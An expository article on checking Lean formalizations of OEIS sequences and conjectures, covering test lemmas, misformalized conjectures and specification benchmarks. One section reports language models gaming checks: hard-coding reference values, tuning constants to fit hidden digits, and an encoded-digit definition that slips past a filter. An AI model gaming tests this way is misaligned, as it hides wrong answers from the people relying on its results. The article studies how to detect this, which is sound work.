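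The 2022 figures allow a rough estimate of how many wrong definitions were kept. A further 100 terms were available for 12,639 programs, which leaves 15,348 without them. At a failure rate of 8%, about 1,200 of those would be wrong. Checks against shorter b-files will have caught some of these, but the failure rate may also be higher in this group, because Gauthier and Urban expect their system to go wrong most often on sequences with very few terms. Most of the kept definitions are probably right, but several hundred wrong ones would not be surprising.

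Moreira and Stubbs also proved more than 1.6 million theorems about the values of these definitions, an average of about 63 per definition. The theorems rule out compiler errors, but they don't make the definitions more likely to be faithful.

### The criticism on SeqFan

Moreira and Stubbs announced Sequencelib on SeqFan, a mailing list for OEIS enthusiasts, on January 22, 2026. Three days later Andrei Zabolotskii replied that he liked the project but that it accepted the 2022 programs uncritically whenever it found no counterexample. They "still can be wrong, or conjectural at best," he wrote, and he gave several kinds of example:

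- A001231 and four other sequences have the keyword "more", and some of them also have "hard". Zabolotskii saw no reason to expect the programs for them to be correct.
- The program for A105062 is "almost surely incorrect". He thought that it might really compute a different sequence, A000120, shifted by one place. A000120 counts the ones in the binary form of n.
- A003860 has the keyword "full", which marks a finite sequence with all its terms listed. A definition should therefore be undefined after the last term.
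- A193840 has the keyword "dead", and he suggested leaving out such sequences altogether.

The finite sequence poses a different problem from the others, which more held-out values would not solve. A Lean function from ℕ to ℕ returns a number for every input, so the program keeps returning numbers after the sequence ends, where there are no reference values to check them against. One solution is to use the output type `Option ℕ`, which allows "no value" as a result, and to add a test lemma that the definition returns "no value" after the last term.

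Moreira answered on January 28 that Sequencelib now had a system of tags. Sequences with the keywords "hard" or "more" and few known values get the tag "low confidence". He added that the next version might remove or replace some of these definitions.

The tags are a sensible first step because they warn about definitions that have had little testing. They are less useful for finding individual errors, since a correct program for a short sequence gets the warning, while a wrong program for a sequence without either keyword may not. It would help to record, for each definition, how many of the matching values were held out from the search. Zabolotskii suggested taking programs from jOEIS, a collection of Java programs for OEIS sequences, which he considered more reliable.

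### Language models that write down the table

A language model that translates a description starts from the text, but it can still fit its definition to values it has memorized or been shown. In the crudest case it copies them into the code:

```lean
def numGroups : ℕ → ℕ
  | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 => 1
  | 4 | 6 => 2
  | 8 => 5
  | _ => 0
```

This definition matches the number of groups with n elements (A000001) for n = 0 to 8 without referring to groups. It fails at n = 9, where the correct value is 2.

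O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks*, measured how often models writing Python fit their programs to the reference values. They chose 1,000 OEIS sequences, half from the oldest entries and half recently added, with equal numbers tagged "easy" and "hard". The prompt gave each sequence's name and the comments from its entry, and warned that a program using a lookup table would fail.

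To detect such tables, the researchers gave each program to GPT-4o along with six examples that a person had judged. On new programs, its verdicts agreed with a person's 95% of the time, compared with 86% without the examples. A flagged program scored zero even if its outputs were correct.

| Share of programs flagged | Recent, easy | Recent, hard | Old, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8% | 66.7% | 73.2% |
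| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8% | 37.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2% | 22.0% | 47.2% |
| o3 | 2.4% | 12.0% | 16.4% |

Models used tables far more often when the sequence was hard to compute. They also used them more often for old sequences, perhaps because they had memorized the values, although old sequences may also be harder to program. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because models also wrote tables for sequences too new to be in their training data. For those sequences, they may have worked out a few terms while reasoning, copied them from the comments or made them up.

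In a later update, the detector never flagged GPT-5, but it flagged Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22% of the hard sequences. Both models date from 2025, so current models may have different rates. The contrast suggests that the flagged behavior depends on a model's training as well as its capability.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler version of the problem in newer models. The paper presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Many require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only calculate approximately, such as the value of an integral. The prompt gives at most five significant figures of the number, and the checking software compares up to 20 digits, so most of the digits checked are hidden from the model.

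The reference values are not secret, and a model can calculate the integral more precisely and then adjust a formula until it fits. One rejected answer consisted of a plausible expression plus π/104. Another contained the coefficients 11/146 and 1/1,813,961, which had no apparent origin in the problem. HorizonMath therefore instructs a second language model to reject answers with hard-coded decimals, coefficients that look tuned, or numbers that exist only to encode the known digits. The second model must also reject numerical methods, such as approximating the integral directly.

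GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 10 problems under these rules. Another 50 of its answers matched numerically but failed the screen, so numerical agreement alone would have given it a score of 60. Some of those 50 used forbidden numerical methods instead of fitted constants. Wang and colleagues caution that the screen can wrongly pass or wrongly reject an answer. Adamczewski also points out that passing is evidence but not a proof.

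### Keeping the test independent

If a pipeline hides some terms for a final check, they should usually come from far into the b-file. A model is less likely to have memorized the 7,000th term than the seventh, and writing 7,000 cases into a definition is impractical. The software should choose the hidden terms before the model starts and should not reveal which ones failed.

How often the hidden values are used also matters. Suppose a wrong definition has a 5% chance of passing the final check. If a pipeline keeps requesting new definitions until one passes, and the first 20 are all wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes, assuming the attempts are independent. It is better to draw a fresh set of hidden values after each failure.

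When there are too few values to hide some from the model, one can compute new ones. A slow program that follows the description literally is often enough for small inputs, and the programs in the OEIS entry or in jOEIS may handle larger ones. The new values help only if they are independent of the definition. If one model writes both the definition and the test program, both may contain the same misinterpretation of the description. If the model copied its definition from the program in the entry, running that program will reproduce any error in it.

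Computing new values of A046859 is not feasible, but one can still test parts of its definition. A definition that follows the text must include the two-input Ackermann function, which has many known values, given by formulas such as A(2, n) = 2n + 3 and A(3, n) = 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3. The fitted definition has no two-input function, which is itself a reason to reject it as a translation.

Software can reject the obvious case tables by looking for reference values among the constants in the code. It needs some tolerance, since a correct definition of the Fibonacci numbers contains the starting values 0 and 1. Such a filter is also easy to get around:

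```lean
def numGroups (n : ℕ) : ℕ := 11121215 / 10 ^ (8 - n) % 10
```

This definition has no cases, but it reads the answers for n = 1 to 8 from the digits of one large number. A person or a language model would notice that the number has nothing to do with groups. Checking the definition against hidden values also exposes the problem, because it returns 5 for every n from 8 onwards.

Finally, among definitions that pass, one should prefer a short one that follows the text. Shortness alone is not enough, as the logarithm made of Fibonacci numbers shows. In a good translation, each part of the description corresponds to something in the code, and anything left over needs an explanation. For A000195, such a definition takes one line:

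```lean
noncomputable def floorLog (n : ℕ) : ℕ := ⌊Real.log n⌋₊
```

The brackets mean "rounded down to a natural number". Lean cannot run this definition because Mathlib's real logarithm is noncomputable. A pipeline that accepts only definitions it can evaluate would therefore reject it and might keep the Fibonacci version instead.

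## Errors outside the tested definition: the OEIS conjectures

A formal conjecture about a sequence contains the sequence's definition and a claim about some range of inputs, and it may also use other functions. Known values of the sequence test only the definition, so the rest of the conjecture can be wrong even if every value matches.

Here is a small example with `numDivisors` and the correct `totient` from earlier:

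```lean
theorem test_four : numDivisors 4 = 3 := by decide
theorem test_six : numDivisors 6 = 4 := by decide

theorem target (n : ℕ) : numDivisors n + totient n ≤ n + 1 := by
  sorry
```

The target is true. For positive n, only 1 is counted by both functions, so the counts add up to at most n + 1. Replacing `totient` with `misreadTotient`, whose value is n − d(n) + 1, makes the left side always exactly n + 1, and the theorem is no longer about common factors. Both test lemmas still hold, because neither uses `totient`.

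### The AlphaProof Nexus run

Similar errors turned up in a large set of real conjectures. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, starts from a Lean file with `sorry` in place of a proof. Language models write and revise proof attempts, other models rank them, and a specialized prover called AlphaProof can fill gaps. The system can set the answer to "true" or "false", but it cannot otherwise change the conjecture.

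Tsoukalas and colleagues began with 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS. They asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and suitable for automated proof, and a Gemini-based agent then translated these into Lean. Eight were lost to a Lean upgrade, leaving 492. To guard against misformalization, they required the proving agent to begin by proving test lemmas for the first few terms of each sequence. A definition that gave a wrong value for one of those terms would have stopped the agent at this step.

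The agent found proofs for 44 conjectures that a manual review judged to be correctly formalized and previously unproven. Adamczewski takes this to mean that the reviewers found no misformalizations among the conjectures the system resolved. But the wording would also be accurate if the reviewers had discarded some proofs and kept 44, so the figure does not establish an error rate.

Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, reused all 492 statements in OEIS Open without reviewing them further. Each model had one attempt per conjecture and could spend up to $50 on it. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. Across all the experiments, including some with a $200 limit, models settled 160 conjectures.

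A program called SafeVerify checked that each submission proved the original statement or its negation, with every definition unchanged. This prevents a model from making a conjecture easier. It also prevents a model from correcting a misformalization, so the model gets credit only for settling the faulty version.

### The wrong sequence in A379240

In August, Adamczewski announced the results of *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) on SeqFan and warned that some formalizations might be unfaithful. Less than three hours later, Antti Karttunen, who had proposed one of the conjectures, replied that its claimed disproof was "certainly false".

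The conjecture involves the arithmetic derivative n′, for which Karttunen (2024), in *A369449*, gives a short program. If n is the product of prime powers p₁^e₁ · p₂^e₂ ···, then

n′ = n(e₁/p₁ + e₂/p₂ + ···).

For example, 6′ = 6(1/2 + 1/3) = 5.

Sequence A379240 sorts the positive integers into groups and numbers the groups in order of first appearance. Two numbers normally belong to the same group if they have the same derivative n′ and the same greatest common divisor gcd(n, n′). But if n is divisible by pᵖ for some prime p, for instance by 2² = 4 or 3³ = 27, it gets a group of its own. Karttunen conjectured that one can drop this exception and get the same groups by also comparing the numbers' values in sequence A376418.

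According to Karttunen, the AI had confused A376418 with A129251. The latter counts the primes p for which pᵖ divides n, as the code in OEIS's *A328831* shows. With that function in third place, two numbers collide:

| n | n′ | gcd(n, n′) | A129251(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 = 2³ · 7 | 84 + 8 = 92 | 4 | 1 |
| 60 = 2² · 3 · 5 | 60 + 20 + 12 = 92 | 4 | 1 |

All three quantities agree, so the formal conjecture puts 56 and 60 in the same group. A379240 puts them in different groups because both are divisible by 4. The formal statement is false, so Lean correctly accepted the disproof. This counterexample would refute Karttunen's conjecture only if A376418 also had equal values at 56 and 60. If Karttunen is right that the disproof fails, those values differ, so A376418 and A129251 must disagree at 56 or 60, and may also disagree earlier.

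Test lemmas about A379240 could not have revealed the mix-up, because A376418 appears only in the conjecture, not in the definition of A379240.

Testing the conjecture on small inputs would not have helped much either. With A129251, it can fail only when two numbers that should each have their own group are put in the same one. The only such numbers below 60 are 27, 54 and the multiples of 4. Among these, only 16 and 28 have the same derivative (32), but their greatest common divisors with it are 16 and 4, so they stay in separate groups. The faulty version therefore reproduces the first 59 terms of A379240 and fails at the 60th.

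The formalization may not have used exactly A129251. Adamczewski's paper includes a language model's summary of the disproof, which gives the third quantity as 2 for both numbers. That matches *A129252*, which lists the smallest prime p for which pᵖ divides n, or 1 if there is none. With that sequence, the same calculation applies and the first failure is still at 60.

A value check of the auxiliary function would have caught the error if it had included both 56 and 60. OEIS conjectures often refer to other OEIS sequences, which have their own reference values. It would be easy to require test lemmas for every function in the file that has an A-number, not only for the sequence named in the title.

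### A counterexample at zero

In the same thread, D. S. McNeil pointed out a conjecture that a sequence is defined for every positive integer n. The formal version covered all natural numbers, and a model disproved it by taking n = 0.

The divisor function can produce the same kind of error. No positive number n has more than n divisors, but the first line below is false:

```lean
∀ n : ℕ, numDivisors n ≤ n
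∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → numDivisors n ≤ n
```

The first line fails at n = 0, where `numDivisors` returns 1. The second line adds the missing condition. Values from the OEIS cannot distinguish the two statements, because the table starts at n = 1 and both lines use the same correct definition. The error is in the range of inputs the claim covers.

M. F. Hasler, another SeqFan reader, observed that even "positive" varies in meaning, since the French "positif" includes zero. A formalizer has to determine the range from the OEIS entry and its conventions, including the offset.

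In this case a language model did flag the problem. Adamczewski had one model prove or disprove the Lean statement and another write a plain-language account of the proof, using the OEIS entry as background. The second model's output also stated that the counterexample was outside the range of the original conjecture, but the benchmark had already counted the conjecture as disproved. McNeil suggested a separate category for such cases. Software could also catch many of these errors without a language model by flagging any counterexample smaller than the sequence's offset.

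### Claims that are true by construction

Some of the published proofs are trivial because the formalization assumed the answer. Sequence A383466 gives the largest number of regions into which n regular pentagrams of equal size with a common center can divide the plane. Scott Shannon and Neil Sloane conjectured that the maximum is still 10n² − 5n + 2 for n ≥ 1 when the pentagrams can have any centers and sizes.

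The Lean version contains no geometry. According to the summary in Adamczewski's paper, it represents each arrangement by a natural number C and defines the number of regions roughly like this, where `a n` is the conjectured maximum:

```lean
def regions (n C : ℕ) : ℕ := min C (a n)
```

The largest possible value of `min C (a n)` is `a n`, so the "conjecture" is true whatever `a` is. Test lemmas such as a(1) = 7 and a(2) = 32 would pass because the values of `a` are correct, but they don't test whether `regions` counts regions.

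A145062 has a similar problem. In 2016 Sloane conjectured that this sequence is a shifted copy of one in a figure of a paper by Zhang. The formalization defined Zhang's sequence as a copy of A145062, and the proof then used a shift of 0. The formalizing agent may not have had the figure, in which case it should have reported that it could not formalize the conjecture. The right value check would have been to compare its version of Zhang's sequence with the figure. Reference values taken from A145062 would have matched automatically because the definition was a copy of that sequence.

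A claim can also be wrong because the source is ambiguous. Two Erdős problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried used the word "density" without saying which kind. The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that are in the set. Some sets have no such limit, but every set has a lower and an upper density, which are the lower and upper limits of that share. AlphaProof Nexus found proofs for the natural-density versions. The wording then changed to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, and the system solved those versions too. A finite list of a set's members could not have shown which kind of density the text meant.

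Even when the formalization is faithful, the label "disproved" can mislead if the conjecture has several parts. Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that every term of A263001 after the second is positive and that the value 1 occurs only at n = 1, 4 and 6. A model showed that 1 also occurs at n = 51,156. This disproves the formalized statement, which combines both claims, but leaves open whether every term after the second is positive.

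### Cost as a warning sign

Adamczewski recommended skepticism about any conjecture settled for less than $5. The disproof at n = 0 had cost about $1, and one disproof of the A379240 conjecture had cost less than $1. Adamczewski's impression was that conjectures settled for more than a few dollars had a good chance of being correctly formalized.

The reasoning is sound, though limited. Many misformalizations make a statement trivially true or give it a counterexample at an edge case, and a capable model finds such shortcuts quickly. If a model settles an apparently difficult conjecture for a dollar, it makes sense to read the formal statement before accepting the result.

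But many correctly formalized conjectures are cheap to settle too. Adamczewski's paper lists the 100 most expensive of the 153 conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 solved. Fifteen of these cost $3 or $4, and the 53 unlisted ones cost no more, so the rule flags at least 68 of the 153, or 44%. One flagged proof cost $3 and uses a normal argument about sums of divisors to show that A193279(n) = n for every even perfect number n. Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention, so it is unsurprising that some were easy.

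The rule also misses errors. The empty pentagram proof cost $10, twice the $5 threshold. The paper lists the A379240 disproof at $6, although another run had found one for less than $1. The cost depends on the model and on luck as well as on the statement. GPT-5.5 spent an average of $6 per solved conjecture and Claude Opus 4.8 spent $10, so a fixed threshold is stricter for one than for the other. It will also need to change as prices do.

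Some misformalizations are real mathematical problems that can cost as much to solve as the intended ones, or more. When AlphaProof Nexus worked on a problem from Ben Green's list, it first solved a version about real-valued functions, and Green then clarified that the intended problem was about complex-valued functions. If no model settles a misformalized conjecture, there is no solution cost to check. The rule therefore cannot be applied to 332 statements in OEIS Open.

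For disproofs, checking the counterexample is usually a better test than looking at the price. Sun conjectured in the entry for A263326 that, for any fixed positive integers k and s, the sums of 1/(d + k)ˢ over the divisors d of n have different fractional parts for different n. A model disproved this for $25 with k = 31, s = 1 and the numbers 5 and 1829 = 31 · 59. One can check it by hand:

- For n = 5, the sum is 1/32 + 1/36.
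- For n = 1829, it is 1/32 + 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1860.

The last three fractions add up to 155/5580 = 1/36, so the sums are equal. This refutes the conjecture whether or not the Lean file was faithful. For A379240, the same check would have meant looking up A376418 at 56 and 60. A proof has no single input to check in this way, so someone has to read its formal statement.

### How risky sequence conjectures are

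Adamczewski considers misformalization relatively unlikely for conjectures about integer sequences, because they generally involve only integers and elementary operations. Conjectures in other fields may depend on long chains of Mathlib definitions, any of which the formalizer might misunderstand.

This is plausible, and the n = 0 error is easier to find than a wrong condition deep inside a definition from algebraic geometry. But the errors above occurred even though the concepts involved were elementary. A379240 involves nothing more advanced than divisibility, and its formalization failed because it used the wrong sequence. The pentagram conjecture is about geometry, even though its values are whole numbers. In such cases, test lemmas may give false confidence because the sequence was probably the easiest part to formalize.

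The four faulty formalizations described here (A379240, the n = 0 case, A383466 and A145062) make up 2.5% of the 160 settled conjectures. This is a minimum because nobody has reviewed all 160. A second checking program, Comparator, also rejected Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to five conjectures because their Lean formalizations had what Adamczewski's paper calls an unusual defect. The paper does not specify the defect, so it is unclear whether these five are unfaithful.

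The error rate is also likely to be higher among settled conjectures than among all 492, because faulty statements tend to be easier to settle. Suppose that 25 of the 492, about 5%, are misformalized. If a model settles 20 of those and 127 of the other 467, then 20 of its 147 results, or about 14%, concern the wrong statement.

Adamczewski argues that the benchmark is still useful for comparing models because misformalizations are unlikely to strongly favor one model. That seems right, but it does not help a mathematician who wants to know whether a particular conjecture is settled. Michael De Vlieger has begun recording some of the results in OEIS entries, such as A340738. Before an editor adds a result, someone should compare the formal statement with the entry, including every auxiliary function and the range of n. Reviewers would need to check a random sample of all 492 statements, solved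 and unsolved, to estimate the collection's error rate.

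## Definitions that cannot simply be run

Most definitions in modern mathematics describe a property, such as being prime or continuous, or a kind of structure, such as a group or a topological space, and so do not return numbers. Even some sequences have definitions that Lean cannot run. In all these cases, test lemmas have to replace value checks, which means proving facts about the definition that mathematicians already know.

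### Values that someone has to prove

Here is Sequencelib's noncomputable definition of the powers of primes:

```lean
noncomputable def PowersOfPrimes : ℕ → ℕ
  | 0 => 1
  | 1 => 1
  | n + 1 => nth IsPrimePow (n - 1)
```

The OEIS lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 from index 1 on, so the value at 6 should be 7. `#eval` cannot confirm this, but a short proof can. At input 6 the last line applies with n = 5 and gives `nth IsPrimePow 4`, which is the fifth prime power because `nth` counts from 0. By Mathlib's theorem `Nat.nth_count`, if m has a property and exactly k smaller numbers have it, then `nth` returns m at k. So it is enough to show that 7 is a prime power and that exactly four smaller numbers are prime powers (2, 3, 4 and 5).

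The proof depends on whether `IsPrimePow` holds for each number up to 7. If Mathlib's definition included 1 as 2⁰, the fifth prime power would be 5 and the test lemma would be false.

Sequencelib's automatic value theorems are not available for definitions that cannot simply be run, because the software gets each expected value by running the definition. Moreira and Stubbs plan to obtain these values another way.

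### Counting groups

A group is a set with an operation that is associative, has an identity element and gives every element an inverse. The integers with addition are an example. Two groups are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their elements. OEIS sequence A000001, *Number of groups of order n*, counts the groups with n elements, treating isomorphic ones as the same. Its values for n = 0 to 8 are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 5.

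Sequencelib defines this sequence in two ways and proves that they agree. A third definition comes from the Lean community's forum, where Meiburg (2024), in *Groups up to isomorphism*, asked whether it was correct. Its last lines are:

```lean
noncomputable def A000001 : ℕ → ℕ :=
  fun n => Nat.card (GroupUpToIso (Fin n))
```

`Fin n` is a standard set with n elements. `GroupUpToIso` collects the possible group structures on it and merges isomorphic ones, and `Nat.card` counts the results. It would be easy to forget the merging. The counts for n = 1 to 4 would then be 1, 2, 3 and 16 instead of 1, 1, 1 and 2, so checking n = 2 would expose the error.

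Some values are easy to prove for infinitely many n. OeisWiki's *Number of groups of order n* notes that for each prime p there is one group with p elements and there are two with p². All of these groups are commutative, meaning the order of the two elements in a product does not matter. Checking these values therefore cannot expose a definition that counts only commutative groups, which first gives a wrong value at n = 6.

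Proving the value at 6 takes some group theory. There are about 10²⁸ ways to fill in a 6 × 6 multiplication table, so Lean cannot simply try them all. The usual argument goes like this:

1. By Cauchy's theorem, a group with 6 elements has an element a of order 3 (a³ = 1, but a ≠ 1) and an element b of order 2. Its elements are therefore 1, a, a², b, ab and a²b.
2. The elements 1, a and a² form a subgroup with half of all the elements, and any such subgroup is normal. This means that bab⁻¹ also lies in it, so bab⁻¹ is a or a².
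3. Either choice determines the whole multiplication table. If bab⁻¹ = a, the group is commutative and isomorphic to the integers modulo 6. If bab⁻¹ = a², it is the group of symmetries of a triangle.
4. These two groups are not isomorphic, because only the first is commutative.

The first three steps show that there are at most two groups, and the last shows that there are at least two; proving an exact value requires both bounds.

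*Classifying Groups of Order up to 31 in Lean 4*, a project by second-year students at Imperial College London, proves that every group with at most 31 elements is isomorphic to exactly one of 93 groups in its library. The OEIS counts for orders 1 to 31 also add up to 93. Order 32 alone has 51 groups. *Counting groups*, by Conway, Dietrich and O'Brien, tabulates the number of groups for every order below 2048, so this sequence lacks formal proofs rather than known values.

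### Properties need positive and negative examples

In Lean, a property is a function whose output is a statement. A sequence is periodic, for example, if it repeats after some fixed number of steps p. A translator might write:

```lean
def IsPeriodic (f : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ p : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, f (n + p) = f n
```

Lean cannot evaluate this definition of a periodic sequence by trying cases, because n ranges over infinitely many numbers. The definition is wrong because it allows the period p to be 0. Every sequence repeats after zero steps, so every sequence satisfies it. A natural test lemma is that the remainders of n after division by 3 (0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, ...) are periodic. This lemma does not reveal the error, because it is provable under the wrong definition, as are similar lemmas about any other periodic sequence.

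No number of positive examples can reveal this error. A negative example can, such as the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., which never repeats. Here is the corrected definition with a proof of that test:

```lean
def IsPeriodic (f : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ p : ℕ, 0 < p ∧ ∀ n : ℕ, f (n + p) = f n

theorem not_periodic_id : ¬ IsPeriodic (fun n => n) := by
  rintro ⟨p, hp, h⟩
  have h0 : 0 + p = 0 := h 0
  omega
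```

The proof assumes that the sequence has a period p. Comparing the terms at 0 and p gives p = 0, which contradicts the new condition.

The choice of examples matters as much as having both kinds. The table shows how four versions of the definition classify four sequences. The sequence `min n 1` is 0, 1, 1, 1, ..., which is not periodic because it repeats only after its first term.

| Version | 5, 5, 5, ... | `n % 3` | `min n 1` | `n` |
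|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | periodic | periodic | not | not |
| Allows p = 0 | periodic | periodic | periodic | periodic |
| Requires every p to work | periodic | not | not | not |
| Ignores the first few terms | periodic | periodic | periodic | not |

All four versions accept the constant sequence, so it is useless as a test here. The positive example `n % 3` and the negative example `min n 1` are together enough to reject the three wrong versions. A negative example that only just fails the definition is usually the most informative.

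An unsuccessful proof attempt is harder to interpret than a wrong value. If a model cannot prove a test lemma, the definition may be wrong or the proof may just be difficult, so it makes sense to try proving the lemma's negation as well. With the faulty definition, Lean accepts a one-line proof that 0, 1, 2, 3, ... is periodic, which shows that the definition is wrong.

### Program specifications

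Software researchers test specifications in much the same way. A specification is a property of inputs and outputs, so it should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) describes a simple way to make wrong outputs by altering correct ones. The software flips a true/false value, adds or subtracts a number from 1 to 10, changes or appends a character in a text, or drops or inserts an element in a list. It generates at most five altered outputs per test and scores a specification by the share it rejects. Precise specifications usually scored above 0.66. The method also found a few specifications that people had labeled as strong even though they rejected a correct output.

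Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, built a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean with a median of 5 positive and 12 negative tests each. One task is to remove the element at position k from a list, counting from 0. The reference specification has three conditions on the output. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and k = 2, the correct output is 1, 2, 4, 5, and each altered output breaks exactly one condition:

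| Condition | Altered output that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The output is one element shorter than the input | 1, 2, 4 |
| Elements before position k stay the same | 2, 2, 4, 5 |
| Elements after position k move one place to the left | 1, 2, 4, 4 |

If a model omits one of the conditions, one of these tests will show it. This design would also suit mathematical definitions, with one negative example for each condition in the text. Altered outputs need some care, though, because if a task allows several answers, such as "return a prime factor of n", changing a correct output can produce another correct one.

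Random changes can also produce wrong outputs that are too easy to reject. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* instead runs mutants of the reference program and uses any output that differs from the reference program's as a negative test.

Ye and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models in 2025, and OpenAI's o3 did best. On the first attempt, 52.3% of its specifications rejected wrong behavior and accepted all correct behavior, as far as proofs and tests could show.

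*CLEVER* (2025) has 161 tasks and is stricter. Its specifications are noncomputable, and a model must prove that the specification it writes is equivalent to a hidden reference. The model must also write a program and prove that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one task. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested newer agents, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 59 tasks.

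They also found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all 80 findings. In 21 tasks, the writer of the specification had misinterpreted the description. Most of the other errors were mistakes in expressing the meaning in Lean. The most common of these, in 15 tasks, was writing "P and Q" where the text meant "if P, then Q". For example, suppose a function should return the largest element of a list if the list is not empty. With "and", the specification requires every list to be non-empty, so no output is acceptable for the empty list and no program can meet it.

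CLEVER's equivalence test requires that any program meeting one specification also meets the other. This is trivially true if no program can meet either, so the test can miss this error. Sosso and colleagues recommend requiring a program that provably meets each specification. Such a program is a positive example that rules out specifications that reject everything.

An earlier group had tested CLEVER's specifications on automatically generated inputs and flagged 18 as defective. The audit's total was 80, which suggests that such tests find only a minority of the errors, at least when they aren't designed for the specification being tested.

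### Tests for structures

For a structure such as a group, the simplest tests are again known examples and non-examples. The integers with addition should be a group, but the natural numbers with addition should not, because 2 has no inverse. If the translation omits associativity, both tests still pass, because the integers meet the remaining conditions and the natural numbers still lack inverses.

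Checking a uniqueness theorem can reveal that a translated definition of a group omits associativity. All groups with three elements are isomorphic, but this is false without associativity. For example, suppose a structure has an identity e and two other elements, a and b, with a·a = b·b = e and a·b = b·a = a. Each element has an inverse, but the structure is not isomorphic to the usual three-element group, where a·a = b. The faulty definition allows both structures, so the theorem fails for it.

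For advanced structures, even one nontrivial example can be too hard to construct. In *Formalising perfectoid spaces*, Buzzard, Commelin and Massot (2019) defined perfectoid spaces in Lean. The definition takes only a few lines but depends on a large amount of topology and algebra. Their only example at the time was the empty perfectoid space.

Proving that the empty space is a perfectoid space took some work, because a perfectoid space carries a collection of rings that must fit together properly. But the example hardly tests the central condition that every point has a neighborhood built from a "perfectoid ring". The empty space has no points, so it would meet this condition even if no ring could satisfy the definition of a perfectoid ring. *What is the point of computers?* (2021), Buzzard's later account, explains that he and his collaborators knew they lacked many of the prerequisites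 for Scholze's serious theorems about these spaces.

The match with the literature also depended on mathematics that the team had not formalized. The underlying space has two natural topologies, and a published theorem shows that they are the same. The team used the more convenient one and estimated that formalizing the theorem would take months. The evidence was better for some of the building blocks. For instance, the team proved the universal properties that characterize the completion of topological rings. Otherwise, a reader had to rely on their expertise and a careful reading of the code.

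### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In a later project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists formalized a theorem that Scholze thought might be his most important. They finished in July 2022. The theorem states that certain groups, written Extⁱ, are zero for every i ≥ 1. Commelin and Topaz (2023) point out in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* that the theorem would be trivial if the contributors had defined Ext to always be zero, through malice or by mistake.

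Reading all the definitions to rule this out was impractical, since the theorem depends on several thousand of them. The project therefore includes a folder of examples written for mathematicians with little experience of Lean. Commelin and Topaz compare this to the "duck test", in which something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. They say this is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof.

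The Lean community blog's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* goes through the folder. These are some of its tests:

| Object | What the project proves about it |
|---|---|
| Real numbers | They form a complete ordered field, and every other such field is isomorphic to them in exactly one way |
| Profinite sets | They are compact, Hausdorff and totally disconnected spaces, and every such space gives a profinite set |
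| p-Banach spaces | A well-known space of sequences is an example |
| Ext | Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is isomorphic to ℤ/n for n ≠ 0, where ℤ/n is the group of integers modulo n |

The result about the real numbers is the strongest kind of test. "Complete" means that every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The rational numbers are not complete, because the rationals whose square is less than 2 have no least upper bound among the rationals. The uniqueness part of the result then rules out every alternative, so a reader who accepts the formal definition of a complete ordered field does not need to study how Lean constructs the real numbers. For profinite sets, the first half of the result rules out wrong objects, as negative examples would, and the second half ensures that the definition includes every space it should.

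The project also proves that Ext⁰(X, Y) is isomorphic to the group of maps from X to Y. This test alone would not address the worry, because a definition could get Ext⁰ right and set all the higher groups to zero, and the main theorem concerns only the higher ones. The calculation with ℤ/n rules out such a definition. For n = 2, Ext¹(ℤ/2, ℤ/2) has two elements because there are two ways to build a group with 4 elements out of two copies of ℤ/2. The team also proved a universal property that determines the whole family of Ext groups once Ext⁰ is known.

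Commelin and Topaz recommend writing such tests before the definition exists. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a definition as well as a proof, so the team could introduce `Ext` with no content, state the facts it should satisfy, and let other people build on those facts while someone constructed it. This order suits machine translation because a model that writes the tests first cannot choose only those that its definition happens to pass. Until someone fills in every `sorry`, however, there is no guarantee that any definition can satisfy all the stated facts.

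### Test lemmas in Formal Conjectures

*Formal Conjectures* applies this kind of testing on a larger scale. Its README describes a test statement as a "unit test" for a definition or theorem, and an API statement as one that develops basic theory around a new definition. For example, its supporting library defines the density of a set of natural numbers, then proves that a set never has a smaller density than any of its subsets and works out the density of the even numbers.

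| Kind of statement | Total | With a known proof |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 2,144 | 2,109 (98.4%) |
| API | 608 | 598 (98.4%) |

Together they make up 36.4% of the *Formal Conjectures* repository. The remaining 45 statements are unproved tests, so they record only what someone expects to be true and are not yet evidence.

The testing is also uneven. Supporting statements (tests, API statements and a few textbook results) make up 81% of the OEIS collection but only 19% of the collection of Erdős problems. This is probably because a sequence comes with a list of values that Lean can often confirm by `decide`, while someone has to devise tests for a property of graphs or groups.

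One of the project's corrected definitions shows how much the choice matters. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements one can reach by multiplying at most n generators is no more than C·nᵈ, for some constants C and d. The first formalization required this for every natural number n, including 0:

```lean
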